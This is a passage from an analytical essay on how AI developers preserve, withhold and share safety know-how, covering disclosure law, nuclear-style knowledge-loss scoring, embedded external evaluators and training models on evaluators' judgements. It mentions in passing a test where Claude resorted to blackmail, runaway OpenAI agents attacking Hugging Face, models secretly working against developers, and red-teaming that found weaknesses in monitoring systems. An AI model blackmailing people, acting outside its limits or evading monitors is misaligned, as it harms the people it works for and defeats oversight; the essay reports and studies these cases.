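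Johnson and colleagues seem right that what remains is mostly deciding what to test and whether to believe the result. But it's too early to say how much of that could never be written down. The international network of AI safety institutes completed its first best-practice guidance only in July 2026, according to UK AISI. Nobody has published a comparison of newcomers with and without these guides, which would be the most direct way to find out how much the guides leave out.

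### What developers keep to themselves

Outsiders often can't tell whether know-how is unwritten or withheld. Lynch (2013) discusses secrets in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* partly because they show how unclear the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge can be. A developer that says its testing depends on the staff's experience may be right, or it may have a detailed manual that it hasn't released.

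Some safety work stays inside the companies. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked on OpenAI's coding product, wrote after leaving in 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons. He said most of this work was unpublished and that OpenAI should do more to share it.

An OpenAI researcher replied online that the company had published most of its research on extreme risks, but that there wasn't much of it. A former colleague then said they had met resistance to publishing such work on several projects. The researcher accepted that others had probably been blocked and that their own experience was unusual.

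The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers had to convince several members of staff before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival ones. Two Anthropic researchers, asked privately in 2023 and 2025, described a policy that favours publishing, though they said teams still weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

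People inside and outside the companies have suggested four main reasons for withholding safety work:

- **Commercial value.** A method that stops a model from cheating on coding tests also makes a better coding product.
- **Dual use.** A collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is useful to attackers, much like a collection of computer viruses.
- **Effort.** A publishable paper takes weeks, and some companies reward staff more for improving a product.
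- **Reputation.** When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test, much of the press coverage treated this as a fault peculiar to Claude.

This is strong evidence that developers withhold some safety research, but weak evidence about how much they withhold or which reason matters most. It comes from a handful of people, several of them anonymous. French-Owen did not work on a safety team, and the *Financial Times* report was about research in general. Researchers whose papers a company blocked have more reason to speak up than those whose papers came out on time, though confidentiality agreements may keep some of the first group quiet. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's count of 80 safety papers doesn't help much in estimating how much is withheld, because nobody knows how many projects produced no paper.

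The effort of writing alone could explain much of the gap. A team that has fixed a problem has little reason to spend another month explaining the fix to strangers, even if nobody wants to hide it. It matters which of the four reasons dominates, because they call for different remedies. Paying for technical writers, for example, would reduce the team's effort but wouldn't ease a manager's fear of bad headlines.

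Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who worked at self-driving car companies and found that the companies withheld crash data partly because it gave them a competitive advantage. AI developers may have a weaker commercial motive to withhold safety know-how, since a disaster could affect everyone and a customer gains little by choosing the supplier least likely to cause one. But developers have more reason to withhold a safety technique if it also makes their product more reliable.

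### What the law lets them withhold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

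Nobody has to approve a redaction in advance. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but would first need reason to suspect that a passage was hidden only because it was embarrassing.

Developers can also avoid having to redact details by leaving them out. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" matters such as setting thresholds, but it doesn't require instructions that another team could follow, so a company can comply without mentioning most of its know-how.

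Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, regulators see more of a company's safety documentation than the public does. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and, for each model that poses systemic risk, a report redacted only where national security law requires it. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see a little of the raw material that evaluators work from. The public gets a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

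Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they receive. An official who reads several companies' reports may notice that one company has a much better way of eliciting dangerous abilities from its models. The official could ask the other companies harder questions but generally couldn't share the method with them, even though their staff most need it.

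In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to them, and abilities that could endanger the public. The full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what a member must share or whether anyone enforces the agreement. A warning about a new way past a safeguard would fit the announced scope better than a tester's advice on how to run a good evaluation.

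Companies sometimes cite competition law as an obstacle to such sharing. In the United States, courts generally judge exchanges of information between rivals case by case and worry most about those that help companies coordinate prices or output. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, partly because the information is technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. A warning that a certain prompt defeats several companies' safeguards seems similar in both respects. Developers have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

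Rivals take a bigger legal risk when they agree on *how much* safety to provide. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler, in technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning-fluid tank. By analogy, AI developers could probably share a test for sabotage, but they would need legal advice before agreeing that nobody would run a more demanding one. An agreement to delay releases could also raise problems, even if it was meant to make the releases safer.

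### Does trade secret law protect the wrong part?

The safety know-how that a developer can claim as a trade secret, such as a list of failed methods or a private set of questions, is also what another organisation could use soonest, because it fits in a document. Trade secret law therefore gives a developer a reason to write its safety know-how down and keep it secret. Writing it down helps preserve it, but other developers may repeat expensive mistakes because they can't see it.

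Defenders of secrecy reply that some of this material is dangerous, and that companies would invest less in safety research if rivals could copy the results at once. How convincing this is depends on the material. These examples are illustrative:

| What the developer has | Would it be useful on paper? | Main risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat its safeguards | Yes | Criminals could use them |
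| A private set of test questions | Yes | Developers could train models on them |
| A training method that reduces cheating | Mostly | Rivals could improve their products |
| An account of how graders came to see a model's reasoning | Yes | Bad publicity |
| A tester's sense that a score is too low | Hardly | Little |

Developers have strong reason to keep the prompts and questions secret, though they could still explain how they found or wrote them. The case for withholding the account of the accident is weak. Redwood Research could collect Anthropic's cases because Anthropic had disclosed them. Other companies could then check their own training for the same fault without learning anything that would help them build a stronger model.

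Deciding whether to publish the training method is harder. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A developer that publishes a similar method today might make its rivals' models safer but also help those rivals move faster. People who think the race between developers is the main danger could reasonably want the method kept secret, while those who expect the rivals to release their models anyway would probably want it published.

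Developers have often compromised by publishing a paper and withholding the code or the trained model. Readers then have to supply the missing know-how themselves, which used to take considerable skill. AI coding agents may be weakening this protection. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) warns that such agents could help people get around safeguards by building or modifying harmful biological AI tools. In October 2026 UK AISI published tests of whether leading agents could re-create biological tools from limited information. If they can, a paper reveals more than its authors intended. The same agents could also help a small safety team rebuild an evaluation from a published description, so withholding the description now deprives that team of more than it would have a few years ago.

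## How can a developer or a regulator track and preserve it?

A developer can't write down everything its safety staff know, so it also needs to work out whose departure would do the most harm. Nuclear power operators have dealt with this problem for longer, because a station can run for decades and outlast the careers of the engineers who started it up.

### Scoring each post

The nuclear industry usually scores each post on how soon its holder may leave and how hard their knowledge would be to replace, multiplies the two scores, and acts on the highest results. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the US government's electricity utility, has used this method, and South Africa's Eskom uses it in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives the scales in *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017).

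| Score | Attrition risk: when the person is likely to leave | Position risk: how hard the knowledge is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; could significantly affect safety or reliability; takes 3–5 years of training and experience; no ready replacement |
| 4 | The third calendar year from now | Critical, but with some documentation or limited duplication at other sites; takes 2–4 years |
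| 3 | The fourth year | Important, but documents exist or other staff on site have it; recruits are generally available and take 1–2 years to train |
| 2 | The fifth year | Procedural or not critical; procedures are clear and up to date; training takes under a year |
| 1 | The sixth year or later | Common; outside recruits are readily available and need little training |

The product of the two scores sets the priority. At 20 to 25, managers must act immediately, with a dated plan for replacing the person that includes training and shadowing. At 16 to 19, they should plan when and how to recruit and train a successor. At 10 to 15, they should think ahead about how to fill the post. At 1 to 9, they only need to recognise what the post does and decide whether it will need a replacement.

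Here is the method applied to an illustrative evaluation team of five:

| Post | Attrition | Position | Total | What the manager should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, who decides whether to believe a low score | 4 | 5 | 20 | Act now |
| Transcript analyst | 4 | 4 | 16 | Plan the recruitment and training of a successor |
| Infrastructure engineer | 5 | 3 | 15 | Look ahead to filling the post |
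| Junior tester, who runs standard tests | 5 | 2 | 10 | Look ahead to filling the post |
| Biology specialist | 1 | 5 | 5 | Write a retention plan anyway |

The lead's post needs immediate action. Under the IAEA's method, the manager would list what only the lead knows, then give each item an action, an owner and a due date. A trained interviewer might go through 20 old test results with the lead and ask why some looked suspicious. A colleague would then shadow the lead through the next few evaluations, ideally judging each result before hearing the lead's opinion.

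Choosing the colleague is hard. The engineer and the junior tester will probably leave by the end of next year, and the analyst won't stay longer than the lead. The biology specialist will stay, but teaching them would leave one person holding two rare skills. The manager may have to hire somebody or persuade one of the others to stay.

The biology specialist has the lowest total, but the IAEA advises a retention plan for anyone with a position score of 5, since people can leave for reasons nobody predicted. This rule probably matters more at an AI developer than the totals do. A nuclear operator can estimate retirement dates from age and length of service, but safety researchers usually leave for another job, with a few weeks' notice. If five people each have a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 41% chance that at least one will leave, and the manager can't predict who.

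The product also has no unit, so a post that scores 20 isn't twice as risky as one that scores 10. A developer could instead multiply the chance that somebody leaves this year by the months it would take to replace their skill. If the junior tester has a 50% chance of leaving and would take 2 months to replace, the expected loss is 1 month, compared with 2.4 months for a specialist who has a 10% chance of leaving and would take 24 months to replace. The specialist now ranks above the tester, which seems right.

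The IAEA describes the method as proven at many plants and gives case studies from five operators, in the Czech Republic, Russia, the United States, Ukraine and Bulgaria. This is evidence that operators can use the method, but weaker evidence that it reduces knowledge loss, because the IAEA's suggested test of success is that staff carry out more than 80% of the retention plans. Staff can complete a plan without the successor learning to do the job.

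### The truck factor

Software researchers use a simpler measure, the truck factor, which is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project. Avelino and colleagues (2016) estimated it for 133 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Their program identified each file's main authors, then removed the most prolific people one by one until more than half the files had no main author left. In 65% of the projects, the truck factor was one or two.

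A stall isn't always permanent. In a later study of 1,932 projects, Avelino and colleagues (2019) found that 315 had lost all their key developers, and that 128 of these survived because new people took over. Those newcomers could read all the code, and anyone in the world could volunteer, whereas a safety team's successors have less to read and come from a much smaller pool.

File authorship is also a poor guide to judgement, since an evaluation lead may never have written any of the test code. A developer could count people per skill instead. If *n*ₖ is the number of people who can do essential task *k* unaided, then

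truck factor = the smallest *n*ₖ.

The illustrative team has a truck factor of 1. Training a second person to judge low scores would leave it at 1, because there would still be only one biology specialist. The truck factor would rise only if the manager also found a backup for the biology specialist.

The IAEA recommends a similar count, using a table that shows how many people a unit needs for each skill and how many it has, now and after expected departures. In its example, a unit that runs a reactor simulator needs three people who know instrumentation and control but has none. But such tables go out of date. According to *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026), directories of who knows what usually fail because busy people stop updating them.

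### Testing know-how by performance

All these scores depend on someone's judgment of who can do what. A developer can test that judgment by having the team work without the expert and observing the results.

One way is to have a second team repeat an evaluation using only the documents the first team left. The earlier hacking example had a newcomer who got 20% out of a model and an expert who got 45%. Suppose a second team with the expert's notes, but no help, gets 35%. The share of the gap that the notes closed is

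(35 − 20) / (45 − 20) = 60%.

The newcomers and the second team must be different people, because anyone who has run the test once is no longer new to it. Somebody should also read the transcripts to check that the extra successes are genuine. A single repetition gives only a rough estimate. If the second team solved 20 tasks that the newcomers missed and missed 5 that the newcomers solved, the 15-point gain would have a margin of error of about 9 points, and the true share could be anything from about a quarter to nearly all. Several repetitions would narrow that range but would take up several teams' time.

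Another way is to hold a rehearsal without the expert. American bank supervisors have long recommended that bank staff take at least two consecutive weeks off each year, mainly because some frauds collapse when the person running them is away. Their time off also shows whether anyone else can do their work.

Suppose the illustrative team reviews 50 low scores without its lead, who reviews them separately. The lead marks 10 as unreliable. The others catch 6 of those and mark 9 more that the lead had accepted. The lead may be wrong about some of these cases, so the 4 missed scores don't show that the team loses 40% of its ability when the lead is away. The developer needs to rerun the 13 disputed tests with a bigger budget and a different set-up before it can say who was right. If the lead was wrong about most of them, the developer learns that the others judged those scores better than the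 lead did, which is more useful to know than a truck factor.

Rehearsals should use old models, or decisions that the expert will check before anyone acts on them. They also take up the time of a developer's scarcest staff, which is probably why managers prefer scoring sheets.

### Apprenticeship, rotation and recorded reasoning

Some of the best evidence that a company can deliberately spread skill comes from a sales call centre. Sandvik and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some agents to short weekly meetings in which they asked a partner for advice on how to sell. These agents' average sales rose by more than 20%, and the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Paying pairs for their joint results, without the meetings, raised sales only while the payments lasted. This fits Szulanski's finding that low motivation is a smaller obstacle to spreading skill than gaps in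 knowledge and contact. But evaluators would find it harder to judge the advice they get, because they may never find out whether a model was as weak as it looked, while a sales agent learns within the hour whether a new pitch works.

Moving people between teams should raise the truck factor, but it can waste experience, as Lockheed's reshuffles probably did. Secondment, or lending someone to another organisation temporarily, has the same problem. Huckman and Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. Surgeons who had recently done more operations at a hospital had lower patient death rates there, but that practice did not improve their results elsewhere. A seconded evaluator may similarly do worse at first with unfamiliar tools and colleagues, so a placement of a few weeks could end just as it becomes useful.

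Recording the reasons for decisions preserves some know-how with relatively little effort. The closest good evidence comes from hospital shift changes. Starmer and colleagues (2014) taught junior doctors at nine hospitals a standard way to hand over patients, in speech and in writing, and medical errors fell by 23%. The study compared each hospital only with itself before the change, so something else may have contributed. The result may also apply less to tacit know-how, because handovers pass on facts about particular patients, which are easier to convey than the skill of diagnosis.

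AI assistants can now do some of the recording. Sundaresan proposes that each employee's assistant keep the reasoning that comes up during their work and answer questions from colleagues' assistants. Someone with a problem could then learn how a colleague solved it three months ago without interrupting them. Sundaresan built a working prototype but hasn't measured whether it helps a company. He also accepts that such records can capture only what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, and only the part that people mention to the assistant. An evaluator who distrusts a score because it "feels low" might never tell the assistant.

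### Embedded assessors

In autumn 2026 two developers began letting outsiders observe safety work inside the company. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, including the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by runaway OpenAI agents. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. An outsider can't examine those by prompting the finished model.

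Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and developers understand about the developers' systems. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

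Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026). METR's funding comes from individuals, charities and government bodies.

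METR published its first results under these terms on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could therefore disagree with Anthropic in public, but it could not publish all its evidence. In a companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

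OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out several of the terms. Apollo Research describes its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce does the same in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

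| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers during training, testing and internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems later | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
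| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

The publishing rules are tighter than Anthropic's in some respects. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

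Transluce controls its own report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's, though it expects a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

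### Does access spread skill or only observe it?

The published reports will spread little know-how, because they give readers METR's conclusions but not enough detail to do the work themselves. Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and a good method of testing or training would often fit that description.

The people involved may still learn a good deal. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026, and in October METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates* (2026), so the developers learned where their monitoring failed. METR's staff can't pass one company's secrets to another, but they keep a better general sense of where such systems break,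 and no developer can own that kind of skill.

How much outside evaluators learn probably depends on whether they do the work or only review it. The Glasgow physicists needed weeks of hands-on work to learn to measure sapphire. METR will run its own experiments on OpenAI's training run, and Apollo will get tools and computing power for its own tests. Transluce will mostly examine tests that OpenAI has already built, though it can run some of its own. Six people for four months is a lot of contact compared with the sapphire study.

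So embedded assessors could be a modest backup. If a developer lost its evaluation team, METR's six staff might remember how the team had worked and could help train the next one. Nobody has measured how much staff learn from a placement, but an assessor could do so by giving them the same unfamiliar evaluation before and after, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who weren't placed.

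### What regulators can demand

Nuclear regulators check competence directly. American reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. Britain's standard nuclear site licence requires the company running the site to maintain enough staff for safe operation and to control any reorganisation that could affect safety. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to assess the effect on safety before dissolving its Superalignment team.

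AI law requires much less. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't set a minimum number of safety staff or require anyone to show that they can do the job. The state can penalise developers for breaking their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to leave out specific promises about staffing.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice goes further. Signatories agree to give their evaluation teams adequate resources and to staff them with people who have both technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are evaluating. Its examples of suitable qualifications include a PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used evaluation, and three years of relevant work. Every member of the weaker of the two twenty-person teams described earlier could hold these credentials.

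Assessors' access still depends on companies' promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but unlike a bank, it can ask them to leave.

A regulator could test competence by asking for the result of a rehearsal, such as a repeat of last year's most important evaluation by people who weren't involved the first time. It would need skilled staff to judge the result. Government institutes such as UK AISI have some, but they recruit from the same small pool as the developers.

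### What tracking costs

Once a score affects budgets or pay, people will try to change it. A manager who wants another hire can rate everyone's knowledge as unique, and the IAEA warns that managers tend to overrate their best performers anyway. It recommends that the management team review all the scores together. An expert also has reason to stay irreplaceable if a high score brings a retention bonus. It would work better to pay the bonus when the expert's successor passes a rehearsal.

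Staff may resent the exercise too. A list of who is likely to leave could look like a list of the disloyal, and people who fear being on it will hide their plans. The research on monitoring that Sundaresan reviews is mixed. In one study of military officers, close supervision reduced knowledge sharing by damaging relations with superiors. Another study found more sharing when monitoring was meant to develop staff, and no significant effect when it was meant to deter them. A developer would probably get more honest answers by asking people what they would like to teach than by asking when they plan to leave.

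Developers that rely on outside assessors depend on another small group they can't easily replace. METR is working inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so money is not its most obvious constraint. It also disclosed two security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other, they probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

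*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November, two months after Gyges wrote, which suggests that it can be independent but doesn't show that it has any authority Anthropic couldn't revoke.

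A developer could also let its own skill fade because outsiders seem to be handling the work. The IAEA advises nuclear operators that outsource work to include contractors in their plans for preserving knowledge. British nuclear regulators go further and expect an operator to remain an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise to specify the work and judge whether the contractor has done it properly.

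## Does handing the work to AI models turn know-how into property?

A developer can lose skill by giving safety work to AI models, just as it can by leaving the work to outsiders. But the developer owns the model, so if its evaluators' skill ends up in the model's weights, the developer might own that skill too.

### The argument

1. An evaluator instructs a model on how to review test results and corrects its mistakes.
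2. The developer saves the instructions and corrections. Some go into instruction files, which an AI agent reads before it starts a task, and others become training data.
3. Training on the corrections changes the weights until the model's verdicts resemble the evaluator's, including verdicts that the evaluator couldn't have explained.
4. The developer can copy the weights, license them, guard them as a trade secret or delete them.

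If every step works, the resulting skill escapes all four claims about competitive intangibles. It even becomes easier to measure, because the developer can give the model the same 500 old cases before and after each change. A human evaluator would remember the cases the second time. (Somebody still has to know the right answers.)

Instruction files add little to the argument because they are documents, which companies could always own. The third step matters more because it could store skill in a file without anyone having to put it into words. The evaluator keeps the skill too, so the developer gains a model that can do part of the evaluator's job but gains no right over the evaluator.

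American copyright law requires a human author, so it may not protect weights that an automated process produced. Trade secret law suits them better, but a developer that publishes the weights can't delete other people's copies.

Developers already hand a lot of work to AI models. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Claude also wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a share registration filing described in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Neither figure measures judgement. An engineer who rejects two bad versions of a program and accepts the third exercises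 judgement but contributes no code.

### Can a model learn what nobody has stated?

The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka argued in 1991 that companies innovate by repeatedly turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge and back. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026), in *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, add "tacit machine knowledge", meaning knowledge that a model learns from data and that people can't easily put into words. Their example is NotCo, a company whose AI system, Giuseppe, designs plant-based versions of animal foods. An early milk recipe contained dill, and the milk came out green. NotCo's chefs and food scientists made and tasted the recipes and fed their judgements back into the system, which later led them to a successful milk containing pineapple and cabbage.

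Chatterji and colleagues describe five ways in which knowledge moves into, out of and between machines. The safety examples here are illustrative.

| Movement | At NotCo | In safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding: from documents to a model | Ingredient data and old recipes | Old test reports |
| Embedding: from people's tacit skill to a model | Chefs rate the recipes | Evaluators correct the model's verdicts |
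| Extraction: from a model to something people can read | A recipe with pineapple and cabbage | A list of suspicious test runs |
| Assimilation: from a model to people's tacit skill | Chefs start to notice combinations they would never have tried | Evaluators learn to recognise a new kind of cheating |
| Machine transfer: from one model to another | NotCo offers Giuseppe to other food companies | The developer builds its next grading model from the current one |

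Embedding is the step that could turn staff skill into property, but Chatterji and colleagues say only that it partly works. Their essay relies on one company, NotCo, and mostly on press reports about it, and doesn't measure how much of the chefs' skill Giuseppe acquired. In 2021 NotCo still had more than 20 chefs and food scientists working with Giuseppe.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including code, academic papers and jokes, along with records of which ones people had accepted, voted for or given prizes. For each of 42 tasks, they compared three ways of predicting people's choices. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added criteria stated in words, which a language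 model scored. The third, the "full model", was also trained directly on the texts and the choices.

They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a text people preferred above one they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that stated criteria capture is therefore

share = (AUC with stated criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

For short stories on Reddit, this comes to (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%. The full model had learned the other 43% from examples, even though the method using stated criteria had been given up to 144 of them. Stated criteria captured at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 58% to 64% in academic peer review, which is probably the closest of the seven fields to judging safety research.

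This is good evidence for the third step of the argument. Spangher and colleagues do not call the gap tacit knowledge, because they only ruled out other explanations, such as badly written criteria. Their model also learned what people prefer, which may not be what is true. A model trained on a safety team's verdicts would also learn the team's mistakes, and it would have much less data. The peer review tasks included tens of thousands of accepted papers, while a safety team might settle a few hundred hard cases a year.

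A developer that trains only on written criteria may lose the unstated part of its know-how. Spangher and colleagues ranked the same sets of answers, most of them AI-generated, with the full model and with the stated criteria alone. The full model's top answer came, on average, at about the 70th percentile of the stated-criteria ranking, while the top answer under the stated criteria reached only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. They did not test whether the loss grows when a developer trains a model on the stated criteria.

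### Agents don't notice what they lack

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, gave a coding agent tasks from real software projects with unwritten conventions, and it solved 19.1% of them. Supplying all the code each task depended on raised the success rate by only about a fifth. One project wrapped every search query in a standard template, so the agent needed to wrap the stored documents in the same template, but nothing in the code stated this. The agent's program ran without an error but failed every test. Its written reasoning showed no sign that it suspected anything was missing.

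The researchers' remedy was software called PRAXIS, which has the agent practice by rewriting existing functions. It removes a function's body, has the agent rewrite it, then runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. After up to three revisions, the agent writes notes on the conventions it had missed. PRAXIS attaches each note to the relevant code and displays it whenever an agent opens that code, because an agent won't search for a convention it doesn't know it is missing.

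The agent solved 32.1% of the tasks with these notes, and 27.5% with notes it wrote from reading the code without practising. The benefit varied a lot between models. GPT-5.5's score rose from 16.0% to 42.8%, while Qwen3.6-Plus gained less than two percentage points.

A company could recover some of its engineers' know-how this way without asking them, and it would own the notes. That supports Cowan and colleagues' view that much "tacit" knowledge is merely unwritten. But the agent still failed about two thirds of the tasks, and it could practise only because the original function served as an answer key. An evaluator trying to work out whether a low score is genuine usually has no such key.

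People who write instructions for agents also leave things out. Bakal (2026), who works at Yahoo, describes in *Knowledge Activation* how the company wrote 87 "skills", packages that tell an agent how to do a job and which tools and limits apply. In a survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. The paper also cites a study of 2,303 instruction files from other software projects, in which only 14.5% of the files specified any security or governance limits. Some of those projects may have enforced their limits elsewhere, but a safety team can't assume that its colleagues' files will cover its concerns.

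### Staff may hold back

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people will hand over their expertise. The researchers recruited 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources. Each worked through a realistic problem, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager, explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model then turned their answers into a reusable skill, which participants could correct. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that other professionals would reuse the material, and the rest that AI systems would.

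Of the 31 people asked to share their knowledge with professionals, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 (77%) asked to share it with AI. People in the AI group worried more about losing control of their knowledge and about being replaced. The gap was widest for written reasoning, which 87% would share with professionals and 67% with AI, although in such a small sample this difference could be due to chance.

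Most people agreed, so a developer could collect a good deal of know-how despite some reluctance. It could still miss the rarest skills, since a skill that only one person has is lost if that person refuses. The participants were paid $10 to work on an invented case, while a real evaluator might be training their own replacement. A developer can order its staff to cooperate, but a manager can't easily tell when somebody has left out the most useful part.

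### Rivals can copy the model's skill

A rival can copy a model's skill without stealing its weights by training its own model on the first model's outputs, a method called *distillation*. In 2023 a team at Stanford spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train a small model, Alpaca, to follow instructions in a similar way.

The scale has grown since then. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, far more than anyone could have with a human evaluator. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which would mean DeepSeek was copying Claude's judgement as well as its knowledge.

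Terms of service usually forbid distillation, but trade secret law is harder to apply because it normally lets customers learn what they can from a product. A court might still object to how the information was collected. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone may look up a single quote.

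A developer can reduce the risk of copying by keeping its grading and monitoring models in-house, where rivals can't query them. But if it uses the graders to train the models it sells, those models will still pick up some of the graders' judgement. Moving skill into a model therefore makes it easier both to own and to copy. Copying safety skill might do more good than harm, provided the rival wants the careful behaviour as well as the useful answers.

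### People may lose the ability to check

The most serious objection is that the staff who remain may learn less. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with access to an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, those with access averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need to check an AI model's work. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which wasn't statistically significant.

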